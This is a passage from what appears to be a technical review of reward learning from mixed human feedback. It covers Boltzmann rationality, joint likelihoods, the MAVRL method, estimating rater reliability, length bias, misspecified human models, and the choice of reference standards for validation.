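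On the running task HalfCheetah, the average of the models for all six feedback channels performed as well as the best single channel. On Walker2d, a two-legged walking task, it did no better than a typical single channel and sometimes did worse. Preliminary experiments suggested that using a selection of the channels works better than using all six.

Metz and colleagues also tried weighting each channel by the inverse of its uncertainty, which they measured by how much scores varied across several reward models trained on that channel. This addresses random error, but it can give a biased channel more weight, because models that learn the same bias from the same data can produce similar wrong scores. Suppose the models trained on comparisons give an answer scores that vary by 0.1 and average 0.5 too high, while the models trained on ratings give scores that vary by 0.4 and are right on average.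 Inverse weighting gives comparisons 80% of the weight, so the combined score is still 0.4 too high.

### Feedback as a choice

A joint likelihood avoids separate scores altogether. The learner looks for a single reward function that makes all the observed feedback probable. This requires an observation model for every channel, and Jeon and colleagues offer a general recipe for writing one, which they call reward-rational choice. It interprets each piece of feedback as a choice and has three parts:

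- The choice set is everything the person could have done, such as all the possible routes in a demonstration.
- The grounding function ψ translates each option into behaviour that the reward function can score. A route needs no translation, but a sentence does.
- The noisy choice is the Boltzmann formula, applied to the translated options.

P(c | r) = exp(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β·r(ψ(c′))), with the sum running over every option c′ in the choice set

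If an option translates into several possible behaviours, their average reward takes the place of r(ψ(c)).

This gives critiques a formula, provided someone can list what the critic might have said. Suppose that, of the three routes of four, five and seven minutes, the five-minute route crosses the car park and the seven-minute route passes the loading bay. The critic can tell the robot to avoid either place. "Avoid the car park" leaves the routes of four and seven minutes, with an average reward of −5.5. "Avoid the loading bay" leaves those of four and five minutes, with an average of −4.5. With β = 1, a critic who cares only about time says "avoid the loading bay" 73% of the time. A learner that receives "avoid the car park" therefore has some evidence that time is not all that matters.

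The choice set is easy to get wrong when nobody writes it down, as Jeon and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the person steering the robot does not know that the four-minute route exists. They take the five-minute route 88% of the time, but a learner that assumes they are choosing among all three routes assigns that choice a probability of only 26%. The learner will infer that the person dislikes something about the four-minute route, and more demonstrations from the same person will strengthen that inference.

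People may also choose which kind of feedback to give, and a learner that ignores this choice loses information. For example, someone who switches the robot off has decided not to correct it or explain the problem, which suggests that the behaviour was bad. Jeon and colleagues call the choice of feedback a meta-choice and model it with the same formula, using the kinds of feedback as the options.

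### Multiplying the likelihoods

Suppose the learner has n pieces of feedback, c₁ to cₙ, from any mixture of channels. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a reward function after seeing them:

P(r | c₁, …, cₙ) ∝ P(r)·P(c₁, …, cₙ | r)

The last factor is the probability of all the feedback together, which would normally require a model of how one judgement relates to another. If the judgements are independent once r is fixed, it becomes a simple product:

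P(r | c₁, …, cₙ) ∝ P(r)·P(c₁ | r)·P(c₂ | r)· … ·P(cₙ | r)

No channel weight appears here either, but each factor contains a β. Suppose answer A is either one unit better or one unit worse than B. A single choice of A multiplies the odds that A is better by e^β, which is 2.7 for β = 1 and 20 for β = 3. One judgement with β = 3 thus counts as much as three judgements with β = 1. A developer who assumes a β for each channel is therefore setting the weights. Estimating β from data avoids this choice but has other problems.

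The product also depends on conditional independence, the assumption that the channels' errors are unrelated once the reward is given. Channels may still agree, but only because they all reflect r. Jeon and colleagues state this assumption as a condition, while Mehta and Losey assert that it holds for their own Bayesian formula, before they turn to summed losses.

A shared nuisance feature violates the assumption. Suppose ratings and critique scores both measure r with a slant towards length L:

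W₁ = r + d₁·L + e₁ and W₂ = r + d₂·L + e₂

Among answers of equal quality, the covariance between W₁ and W₂ is then d₁·d₂·Var(L), where Var(L) is the variance of length among those answers. It is zero only if length has no effect on at least one channel or if those answers are all the same length. When length affects both channels in the same direction, they agree more often than the product formula predicts, and the learner wrongly counts the extra agreement as evidence about quality.

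If a comparison, a rating and a critique each favour B with a strength equivalent to β = 1, the formula gives odds of 20 to 1 that B is better. If all three reflect one overall impression, the odds should be only 2.7 to 1. If B made that impression only because it was longer, the three judgements are no evidence of quality. A lower β would make the learner less confident but would not change which answer it favours. A developer who has measured L could add the term d·L to each channel's formula, and latent-variable models can allow for some kinds of shared error.

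### MAVRL

For a large reward model, nobody can calculate the joint posterior exactly. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, approximate it with variational inference, which replaces a complicated probability distribution with a simpler one and adjusts the simpler one until it fits. Their method accepts comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, in which a person halts the robot. It does not cover written critiques. Training repeats these steps:

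1. A neural network called the reward encoder takes a situation and an action and produces a mean and a variance for the reward. All the channels share this one encoder.
2. The algorithm draws rewards at random from the resulting distributions.
3. A second network estimates Q, the total reward that an action leads to in the long run. Demonstrations and stops need Q because they reflect where an action leads as well as what it earns immediately.
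4. Each channel's own formula gives the probability of its feedback. Comparisons use Bradley-Terry, ratings use ordered cutpoints, and demonstrations use the Boltzmann formula with Q in place of r. For stops, the chance of a halt rises as the robot's poor actions accumulate.
5. The algorithm adjusts the networks to increase a single objective.

That objective is

Σ over channels of (average log-probability of the channel's feedback) − λ₁·(distance from the prior) + λ₂·(consistency between the rewards and Q)

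Baur and colleagues present the absence of hand-set channel weights as a main advantage of the method. They acknowledge that the noise parameters remain, but averaging within each channel adds another weight. The exact posterior sums the log-probabilities, so 64 comparisons count 64 times. The objective as written in the paper uses each channel's average instead. On the grid tasks, the learner had one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops, so the demonstration's log-probability gets full weight and each comparison's gets one sixty-fourth.

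On three of four tasks, joint training still did much better than averaging separately trained models. On the scale below, a policy trained on the true reward scores 100 and random behaviour scores 0.

| Task | Average of separate reward models | MAVRL |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with sparse rewards | 94.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a cliff | 54.9 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 47.3 | 95.3 |
| Spacecraft landing | 59.9 | 93.5 |

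The gap in the first row is smaller than one failed run in ten would produce. Baur and colleagues attribute the gaps in the other rows to the mismatched scales of separately trained models, and to the fact that two reward functions can assign quite different scores and still lead to the same best behaviour. Averaging two such functions can lead to a different behaviour.

The channels complemented each other. A demonstration showed the rewards along its own path and little else, ratings showed where the goal was, and stops marked the places to avoid. But the full model in these tests also had more feedback than any single-channel model. Baur and colleagues also gave every combination the same total budget, 64 items on the grids, so each added channel left less feedback for the others. The advantage of using all four channels then largely disappeared on the grids. The full model scored 62 on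 the cliff grid, against 99 for demonstrations and ratings, and 46 on the trap grid, against 75 for comparisons alone.

### Corrupting one channel at a time

Baur and colleagues also tested what happens when a channel is much worse than the learner assumes. For comparisons, they generated choices with β = 0.01 while the learner assumed β = 5. For demonstrations, the true β was 0.1 and the assumed value was 10. They added random noise to the ratings that the learner did not account for, and they made the simulated person far more reluctant to stop the robot than the learner assumed. The table shows the share of its normal performance that the full model kept, with the result for the corrupted channel alone in brackets.

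| Corrupted channel | Cliff grid | Sparse grid | Trap grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 90% (79%) | 90% (25%) | 96% (55%) |
| Ratings | 100% (72%) | 100% (51%) | 105% (59%) |
| Stops | 100% (35%) | 90% (22%) | 105% (100%) |
| Demonstrations | 38% (19%) | 50% (10%) | 77% (93%) |
| All four | 43% | 50% | 56% |

The full model kept at least 90% of its performance when comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupted. Corrupting demonstrations cut that share to 38% and 50% on two of the grids, about as low as corrupting all the feedback. Each figure averages only ten runs, with standard errors of up to 17 points, so the exact percentages matter less than the difference between demonstrations and the other kinds of feedback.

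Baur and colleagues call demonstrations the method's weak point but do not establish why. One likely reason is that the learner had only one demonstration, so there were no others to cancel out its random error, which did as much damage as a systematic error. The averaging in the objective would make this worse by giving that one demonstration as much weight as a whole feedback channel.

These results provide little evidence about the biases that human raters show. With β = 0.01, comparisons are almost random, so they do not favour long or flattering answers. The extra noise in the ratings had no consistent direction either. Stops came closest to a systematic error, because a learner that expects an impatient supervisor will treat patience as approval. Even then, the error affected only one kind of feedback, and the three sound kinds could outweigh it.

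When all four channels were wrong at once, each had a different kind of error. A harder test would give several channels the same bias, for instance by having the simulated person overrate routes that stay close to a wall in comparisons, ratings and demonstrations. The channels would then share the same error, and the product formula would produce a more confident estimate with each channel added. The *MAVRL* experiments used only simulated human feedback, and Baur and colleagues leave real human feedback, with its systematic biases, to future work.

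## Weighting feedback by its noise level, and where that fails

The rationality coefficient β that a learner assumes controls how far one judgement can move the fitted reward. A developer who estimates β for each feedback channel can therefore give the noisier channels less influence. This works when the errors are random, but when they are systematic, adjusting β mostly changes how confident the learner is or which channel's bias it adopts.

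### How β becomes a weight

Write Δ for the reward difference r(A) − r(B), so that a rater picks A with probability p = σ(β·Δ). The Fisher information of a comparison measures how precisely it pins down Δ. To calculate it, take the slope of the log-probability of the rater's choice with respect to Δ. This slope is β·(y − p), where y is 1 if the rater picks A and 0 otherwise, and its variance is the information:

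information from one comparison = β²·p·(1 − p)

For two nearly equal answers, p is close to 0.5 and p·(1 − p) is close to 0.25, so halving β cuts the information to a quarter. The standard error of an estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. A hundred comparisons with β = 1 give a standard error of 0.2, and a developer would need four hundred with β = 0.5 to match it. The most precise way to combine unbiased estimates is to weight each by its information, so β acts as an implicit weight.

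β enters twice because a noisy vote counts for less and noisy votes also cancel out more often. Suppose again that A is either one unit better or one unit worse than B, so that each vote shifts the log-odds by β. With β = 1, raters are right 73% of the time, and 100 votes leave a surplus of 46 correct ones, worth 46 in total. With β = 0.5, they are right 62% of the time, and the surplus of 24 votes is worth only 12.

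Very unequal pairs behave differently. If A is better by three units, halving β from 1 to 0.5 only lowers the information from 0.045 to 0.037. Raising β to 3 lowers it to 0.001, because such raters pick A almost every time, so their choices show that A is better but give almost no information about how much better.

### Measuring β on tasks with a known reward

Earlier researchers mostly set β to 1 or to some other constant for every channel. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, measured it instead. They tell a person which reward function to pursue, collect feedback, and choose the β that makes this feedback most probable:

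fitted β = the β that maximises Σ log P(feedback | known reward, β)

They then use the fitted β to learn a reward the learner does not know. The known reward is the standard against which they measure the person's errors.

Most of their tests used simulated people on a grid of 100 tiles in four colours, each with its own reward. The feedback was demonstrations, comparisons and stops. The learner fitted β on four known rewards, with five pieces of feedback for each, and received five more about the unknown reward. Ghosal and colleagues scored it by regret, which is 0 if the learned reward leads to behaviour as good as the true reward would, and 1 if the behaviour is no better than random. When the simulated people were noisy-rational, the fitted β did about as well as the true one. It did much better than β = 1 when people were very noisy.

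In the harder tests, the simulated people planned badly. Some were myopic, optimistic or pessimistic, and others had extremal bias, meaning they judged a route by its most intense moment and neglected the rest.

For demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret under myopia and extremal bias but not under optimism. Under myopia, it also reduced regret for comparisons, but only slightly for stops. When myopia and extremal bias were combined, regret from demonstrations was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 for a learner that knew the exact biases. The standard errors are around 0.1, so the last two figures are not clearly different. In many of the single-bias tests, however, the gap between the fitted β and the correct model was large.

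Part of the explanation is that the best β varied more across reward functions under optimism than under myopia, where a value measured on one task suited the next. But with extreme myopia, the learner still did worse than one with the correct model, even though β hardly varied and the noisy-rational formula described the behaviour closely. This happened because many different rewards explained the behaviour about equally well, so a good fit to the feedback is weak evidence that the reward is right.

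Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, aged 21 to 58. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. The researchers fitted β on four of the rewards and tried to recover the fifth, for a total of 35 trials. They deliberately made the demonstrations hard by having the marker move six steps a second and keep sliding if the person pressed no key. Comparisons had no time limit, and the screen listed how many steps each route spent on each colour.

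| Feedback used | p-value for fitted β against β = 1 |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | 0.34 |
| Learner chooses which to request | 0.0001 |

People made the comparisons almost perfectly, which left little for a better β to improve. The p-values probably overstate the evidence, because 35 trials from seven people are not independent. More importantly, the participants knew what they were supposed to want, so the study measured how well people carry out a stated goal and could not have detected a rater who sincerely mistakes length for quality.

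The large benefit in the last row comes from also using β to decide which kind of feedback to ask for. In the error-free simulation by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the best feedback to start with. Ghosal and colleagues found that this holds for people with a high β, but that comparisons are more informative for people with a low β, even if β is the same for both kinds of feedback. A very noisy demonstrator picks almost at random from a huge set of routes, most of which reveal little, while a comparison can leave those routes out.

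### Why a low guess is usually safer

When no good estimate is available, Ghosal and colleagues advise guessing too low. The delivery robot example illustrates why. The robot's driver cares only about time and can take a route of four, five or seven minutes, but once takes the slowest by mistake. Suppose the learner considers two explanations, the true one and one in which the driver doesn't care which route they take.

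| Assumed β | Odds against the true reward after the mistake | Fastest routes needed to offset it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 to 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 9.5 to 1 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 2,800 to 1 | 7.6 |

A mistake can do unlimited damage, but a good choice has only a limited benefit. If the chosen option is worse than the best one by g units, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most e^(−β·g), which shrinks towards zero as the assumed β grows. After a good choice, that probability is at most 1, three times what it is under the rival explanation. If the driver never makes mistakes, the true reward stays among the best explanations whatever β the learner assumes, so assuming too low a β leaves the learner less certain but does not mislead it.

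The advice depends on two features of these experiments. Ghosal and colleagues gave all candidate rewards the same overall size, so the learner could not compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the reward. A reward model for language usually has no such constraint. If its developer assumes β = 0.5 when the true value is 1, the fitted score differences double. Many developers add a penalty during policy training that keeps the language model close to its starting point. Unless they rescale the scores, that penalty becomes half as strong relative to the reward, so the cautious guess of a low β lets the model move further from its starting point.

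The second feature is that the argument concerns a single channel. With several channels, guessing a low β for one changes its weight relative to the others. In one simulation, the true β was 10 for comparisons and 0.1 for demonstrations, and a learner that assumed a β of 1 for both types requested the wrong kind of feedback.

### A length bias that no β removes

Suppose raters respond to length as well as quality, and their choices follow

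P(A preferred to B) = σ(β·[Δquality + 0.4·Δlength])

The target reward is quality alone. The learner does not know this, so it fits a reward of the form u·quality + v·length with some assumed β. The fitted probabilities match the raters' choices when (assumed β)·u = β and (assumed β)·v = 0.4·β. If the true β is 1, the results are:

| Assumed β | Value of quality (u) | Value of length (v) | v divided by u |
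|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.4 |

Every row ranks all answers in the same order. An answer that is one unit longer can be worse by up to 0.4 units of quality and still win. More comparisons bring the estimated value of length closer to 0.4. We can't detect the problem from the raters' choices, because unbiased raters who truly valued length at 0.4 would choose the same way. A prior belief that length matters little would lower the estimate while data are scarce, but that correction would come from the prior rather than from the comparisons.

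Researchers build the same kind of error into simulations. The biased labeller in *ABC-Align* (2026) uses the true reward plus a fixed distortion in a random direction, and its labels are wrong more often when the distortion is larger. In the simulation in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), the choices were unbiased, but the learner worked from slightly wrong descriptions of the options. Additional comparisons reduced the statistical error but not the effect of the wrong descriptions.

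With two channels, β does affect the answer. Suppose comparisons carry a length bias d₁ of 0.4, while critiques written as edits carry a bias d₂ of 0.1. Treat each edit as a choice of the rewritten answer over the original, and let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of judgements. If the learner knows both values of β exactly and the differences between answers are small, the fitted value of length relative to quality is approximately

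(n₁·β₁²·d₁ + n₂·β₂²·d₂) / (n₁·β₁² + n₂·β₂²)

With equal numbers of judgements, this gives:

| β for comparisons | β for edits | Fitted value of length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.16 |

Changing the βs moves the result between 0.1 and 0.4 but never to zero. The result also moves towards the more consistent channel, which may not be the less biased one. Length is easy to see, so raters who rely on it may be very consistent, and a developer who weights by consistency would then give them more influence. If edits instead favoured short answers, with a bias of −0.2, the two errors would cancel when edits had exactly twice the weight of comparisons. A developer couldn't find that ratio from the channels' noise levels alone and would need to estimate the bias and include it in the weights.

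### Letting β vary between raters

A single β per channel hides differences between people. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let it depend on the rater's traits x:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(x)·[r(A) − r(B)])

Here s(x) is a weighted sum of rater traits, such as age and familiarity with language models. It replaces β and can be negative for raters who tend to pick the worse answer. The method alternates between improving the reward and improving the reliability weights. Each comparison carries information s(x)²·p·(1 − p), so reliable raters' choices count for more.

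The data determine only the product of the reliability s(x) and the reward difference. Doubling every s(x) and halving every reward would leave every probability unchanged, so the researchers fix part of s(x) in advance. In their application, they set the weight of one trait to 1.

They applied the method to PRISM, which contains real human judgements from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Participants had scored answers from several language models, and the researchers turned the scores into 42,306 comparisons. The estimated reliability was 0.28 higher for people aged 55–64 than for the baseline group, and 0.20 higher for those somewhat familiar with language models. It was only 0.01 higher for fluent English speakers, and 0.08 lower for people unsure whether they had used a language model directly.

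The model compares each person's choices with one reward fitted to everybody, so these figures may not reflect differences in competence. Someone who follows the common taste closely looks reliable. If most raters overvalue length, a group that judges by quality alone will look noisy and lose influence. The confidence intervals are very narrow, for example 0.277 to 0.289 for the 55–64 age group, but they cover only the random error that remains if the model is correct.

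### Letting β vary between items

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give every single comparison its own β. An AI detector reads the question, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The comparison then receives

β = σ(k·(θ − D))

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. In the main experiment θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A comparison with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.998, and one with D = 0.6 gets 0.002. In practice, the formula keeps most labels or drops them.

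The experiment used about 29,000 multiple-choice cases covering 29 biases, such as anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first piece of information. Horter and colleagues reduced each case to a correct answer and a biased one. For each question, the training data contained three labels favouring the biased answer and one favouring the correct one, none of them from human labellers. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a language model, and tested the language model on 2,900 new questions.

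With fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, the language model chose the correct answer about 1.7% of the time. Random β values did no better. The item-level β raised the figure to 67.6%, compared with 42.4% for the same language model before any of this training. The improvement also appeared with other mixtures of labels:

| Biased labels per correct label | β fixed at 1 | Item-level β |
|---|---|---|
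| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The length example shows why every fixed β fails. If three quarters of the labels favour the biased answer, its fitted score is higher by ln(3)/β, which is 1.1 for β = 1, 11 for β = 0.1, and positive for every β. Now suppose the correct label has coefficient g and each of the three biased labels has coefficient b. When the two scores are equal, the correct label pulls towards the correct answer with strength g/2, and the biased labels together pull towards the biased answer with strength 3b/2. The correct answer therefore gets the higher score only if g is more than three times b.

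Getting such a ratio requires knowing which labels are biased. The labels don't contain that information, so the detector had to supply it. A smaller experiment, with 21 test questions, compared this with knowing only which questions invite bias. When β depended only on whether the question invited bias, the language model was right 9.4% of the time, no better than the 9.9% for β = 1. When β depended on whether the chosen answer was biased, the model was right 54.6% of the time. Setting β by question lowers g and b together, so their ratio stays the same.

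The main experiment's detector was a small language model that correctly identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of pairs. It needed 20 annotated examples of each bias to reach this accuracy, because it was systematically wrong on some biases and the researchers had to reverse its scores. The detector's accuracy on each bias largely determined the benefit. For the 21 biases on which the detector was right more than 85% of the time, the language model improved by over 80 percentage points. For the four on which the detector was right less than 55% of the time, the improvement was at most one point.

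With a detector this accurate, the simulated human labels may not have added anything. Only a quarter of them were correct, so a developer could have discarded them and trained on the detector's verdicts. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random β values, which does not settle whether the labels helped. The approach would also be less useful against flattery or a confident tone, since AI judges are susceptible to both. A detector with the same weakness as the raters would give their biased labels full weight.

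Item-level weights can also come from the labels alone, provided most of them are right. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, estimate a reliability w between 0 and 1 for each comparison while training a language model directly on preferences. The probability of the recorded label is

w·P(label matches the fitted preference) + (1 − w)·P(label contradicts it)

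A w of 1 keeps the label as given, 0.5 removes its effect, and 0 reverses it. A penalty keeps w at 1 unless the model's prediction strongly contradicts the label. When Luo and colleagues flipped 10–30% of the labels at random, the trained model's win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels grew.

However, their formula gives the data the same probabilities if every label is reversed and every w is replaced by 1 − w. The method resolves this ambiguity by starting from a model trained as if the labels were correct. On data with three biased labels for every correct one, that model would have learned the bias, and the method would probably treat the correct minority as mistakes. Even with a perfect reward model, a single label on a close pair provides little evidence about whether it is reliable. If the answers differ by one unit of reward, with β = 1 and reversed labels as common as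 sound ones, the best possible test for reversed labels misclassifies 27% of labels.

### How wrong the model of the human can be

All these methods use an imperfect model of how people choose. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a small error in that model leads to a small error in the inferred reward. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ.

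Hong and colleagues first prove that, for tasks with continuous actions, a human model can be arbitrarily close to the truth and still produce a reward error of more than half the largest possible squared distance between two candidate rewards. The proof constructs a person who, under the true reward, is far more likely to take the exact actions in the data than the learner's model predicts. The learner's model omits this quirk, so it infers a very different reward. The overall divergence stays small because the person departs from the model only in a tiny interval around each action. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist, since the bias has to coincide exactly with the recorded data.

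A second theorem excludes these contrived cases. It assumes that the log-probability of every action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, with curvature of at least c. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Then, on average over datasets,

squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c)·(divergence between the true and assumed human models)

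Simulations of players who were myopic, held false beliefs about physics or were only half trained supported this. So did a test with ten real people who steered a simulated spacecraft toward a landing pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred position of the pad shrank as the researchers made the assumed human model more like these players. This is encouraging, though the reward had only one unknown number.

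The theorem rules out catastrophes, but a human model that looks almost perfect can still support a reward that favours padding. If two equally good answers differ in length by one unit, then with β = 1 and the length bias of 0.4, raters choose the longer one 60% of the time instead of 50%. The divergence is only 0.02, yet the learned reward for the extra unit of length is 0.4. The squared error is 0.16, about eight times the divergence, which is roughly what the bound permits for a choice near even odds.

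Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) argue in *Human irrationality* that a bias can make a person's behaviour more informative than perfectly rational behaviour would be, provided the learner models the bias correctly. Their example is a driver who has to merge into traffic. A driver who plans well ahead merges the same way whether or not they care about speed, so an observer learns nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver tries to overtake if they care about speed and merges normally if they don't. In a simulation with four possible preferences, full knowledge of the driver's preference amounted to 1.39 units of information. Observing a driver who planned seven steps ahead yielded 0.004 units, and observing one who planned three steps ahead yielded 0.70.

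The formula β²·p·(1 − p) suggests that the same can happen with length. Suppose A is better by three units and β = 1. Raters pick A 95% of the time, and the information per comparison is 0.045. If B is longer and its length is known to raise its perceived quality by two units, raters pick A only 73% of the time and the information rises to 0.197. The known bias moves the raters' choices closer to an even split, so each choice reveals more about the size of the quality difference.

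The benefit disappears if the learner ignores the bias. When Chan and colleagues' learner treated biased people as merely noisy, it could have done better by ignoring their behaviour and keeping its initial beliefs. An approximate correction was often enough. A learner that modelled the person as short-sighted, but used the wrong formula for short-sightedness, still did better than one that treated the person as merely noisy.

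These results come entirely from simulated people. Chan and colleagues explain that nobody can observe a real person's reward function, so researchers who misjudge someone's biases may also misjudge what that person wants and never notice.

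## Choosing a reference standard and drawing a validation sample

Raters who mistake length for quality and raters who sincerely value length can make the same choices, so a developer needs information from outside the ordinary feedback to tell them apart. The usual source is a reference standard, which the developer collects for a validation sample of items.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

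Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They divide a person into a reward function R, which says what the person values, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skills, mistakes and biases. If π is what the person would do in every possible situation, then

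p(R) = π

Even an observer who knew π perfectly could not work out R. Every reward function is compatible with π, because for each one there is a planner that produces π regardless of the reward. A system that has to act without knowing R also has no safe option, because whatever it does, under some reward function its shortfall is at least half the worst possible.

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose a rater always picks the longer of two answers. All these explanations predict that behaviour:

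| What the rater values | How the rater chooses |
|---|---|
| Good answers | Tries to pick the answer they value most, but mistakes length for quality |
| Nothing | Picks the longer answer regardless |
| Picking the longer answer | Picks what they value most |
| Avoiding the longer answer | Picks what they value least |
| Bad answers | Tries to pick the answer they value least, but mistakes length for quality |

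The middle three explanations require little more than a description of the behaviour itself, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The last row is the first with two signs reversed, so it is almost exactly as simple as the first, although a system that believed it would try to produce bad answers. For a real person, the sensible explanation in the first row is probably longer than the middle three because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this point informally and call it a conjecture. They also note that program length depends on the programming language, and that someone could contrive a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

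The solution is to add what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The Boltzmann formula is one such assumption, but they consider it too strong because human errors are systematic. A weaker assumption is that people are close to noisy-rational, which leaves the learner room to adjust the planner. The learner could also study the planner on tasks whose reward it already knows.

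An observer could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want Bob to win, because she is trying to charm him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The steps that led to the call differ between the two cases, but they help distinguish her motives only if the observer can tell what each step in her head represents.

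A reference standard is also a normative assumption. A developer who treats specialists' verdicts as correct on average assumes that specialists have no systematic error on that task. This assumption lets the developer measure ordinary raters' errors, but no further feedback from those raters can show that it is true. Similarly, Bennett and colleagues point out that nutrition researchers who choose a reference instrument implicitly assume that it measures true intake without bias.

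### Four possible reference standards

Nutrition researchers have good reference standards for only a few things. Naska and colleagues list doubly labelled water for energy, urinary nitrogen for protein and urinary potassium for potassium. In each case, researchers know how much of what goes into the body comes out again. Vitamin levels in the blood also rise with intake, but they depend on age, smoking and metabolism too, so they are less suitable for checking a questionnaire. Good reference standards are similarly scarce for human feedback, because only some aspects of an answer have an objective check and the rest need another human judgement.

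The table below compares four candidates. Its entries follow from how each standard works and not from experiments that compare them directly.

| Reference standard | Target reward it defines | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Task with a known reward | The goal that researchers assigned | People may pursue an assigned goal differently from their own |
| Expert adjudication with time and tools | Quality as these experts understand it | Faults that experts miss, and tastes they share |
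| Checkable outcome | The part of quality that the check covers | Luck, and everything the check leaves out |
| Judgement after reflection | What a person endorses after a certain procedure | Effects of the procedure itself |

Tasks with a known reward, such as the game in which seven people steered a marker over coloured tiles, measure slips, poor planning and slow reactions most cleanly, but they can't show whether people have a mistaken idea of quality. They are therefore most useful for demonstrations, where much of the error comes from carrying out a plan.

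Expert adjudication suits written answers better. A tax adviser might spend an hour checking each answer about the tax form against the tax code. This would catch the kind of error that most people missed in the greenhouse gas experiment, although experts miss things too, as they did in the video caption study.

Adding more experts helps less if they make the same mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that correlated errors can shrink a large panel of AI judges to a small effective number of votes. Five experts whose errors correlate at 0.5 count as only about 1.7 independent experts, by the formula for raters who work in groups.

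A checkable outcome, such as whether a program passes its tests or the tax office accepts a form, doesn't depend on anyone's taste. But the tax office may accept a form that contains an error, and acceptance doesn't measure whether the explanation was clear. A developer who used acceptance as the only reference would be treating clarity as worthless, and raters' preference for clear answers would then look like a bias.

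Judgements made after reflection come closest to what many people mean by someone's real preferences. For example, the rater might see both answers again a week later, read the best arguments for each and then decide. But different procedures can lead to different conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky on the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles in which many people's choices violate a standard axiom of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one side. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that the order of questions changes what people say about their own values. A developer who uses reflection as the reference therefore has to specify the procedure in advance, including who presents the arguments and in what order.

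The developer can combine several standards. They could check the tax advice against the tax code, ask an adviser whether it was complete, and ask the person who wrote the question whether they understood the advice. The developer would still have to decide how much each result should count. If they average the three results, the weights become part of the definition of the target reward.

### Answers without a stable preference behind them

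Some judgements may not reflect any target reward. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should establish whether an annotation expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with others. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind.

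Their taxonomy has four categories. A non-attitude is a response with no preference behind it, and they would exclude it or give it less weight. A constructed preference is one that the person forms during the task, so it carries some information but changes with the context. A measurement artifact comes from a confusing task or careless reading. A genuine preference stays fairly stable over time and across equivalent wordings.

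Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these categories in PRISM, the dataset of ratings from people in 75 countries. They found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

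These 44 cases do not show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The classification is also partly circular. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences by whether the content gives people anything to have a preference about, so it is unsurprising that they classified all the inconsistent ratings of generic content as non-attitudes. The overall rate of inconsistency is also unclear. They report that 20% of near-duplicate pairs in PRISM had scores at least 15 points apart and the average gap across all pairs was 23.7 points. For both figures to be true, the inconsistent pairs would have to differ by more than 58 points on average, yet the 44 exact repeats differed by only 35.

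The evidence from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is, is easier to interpret. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

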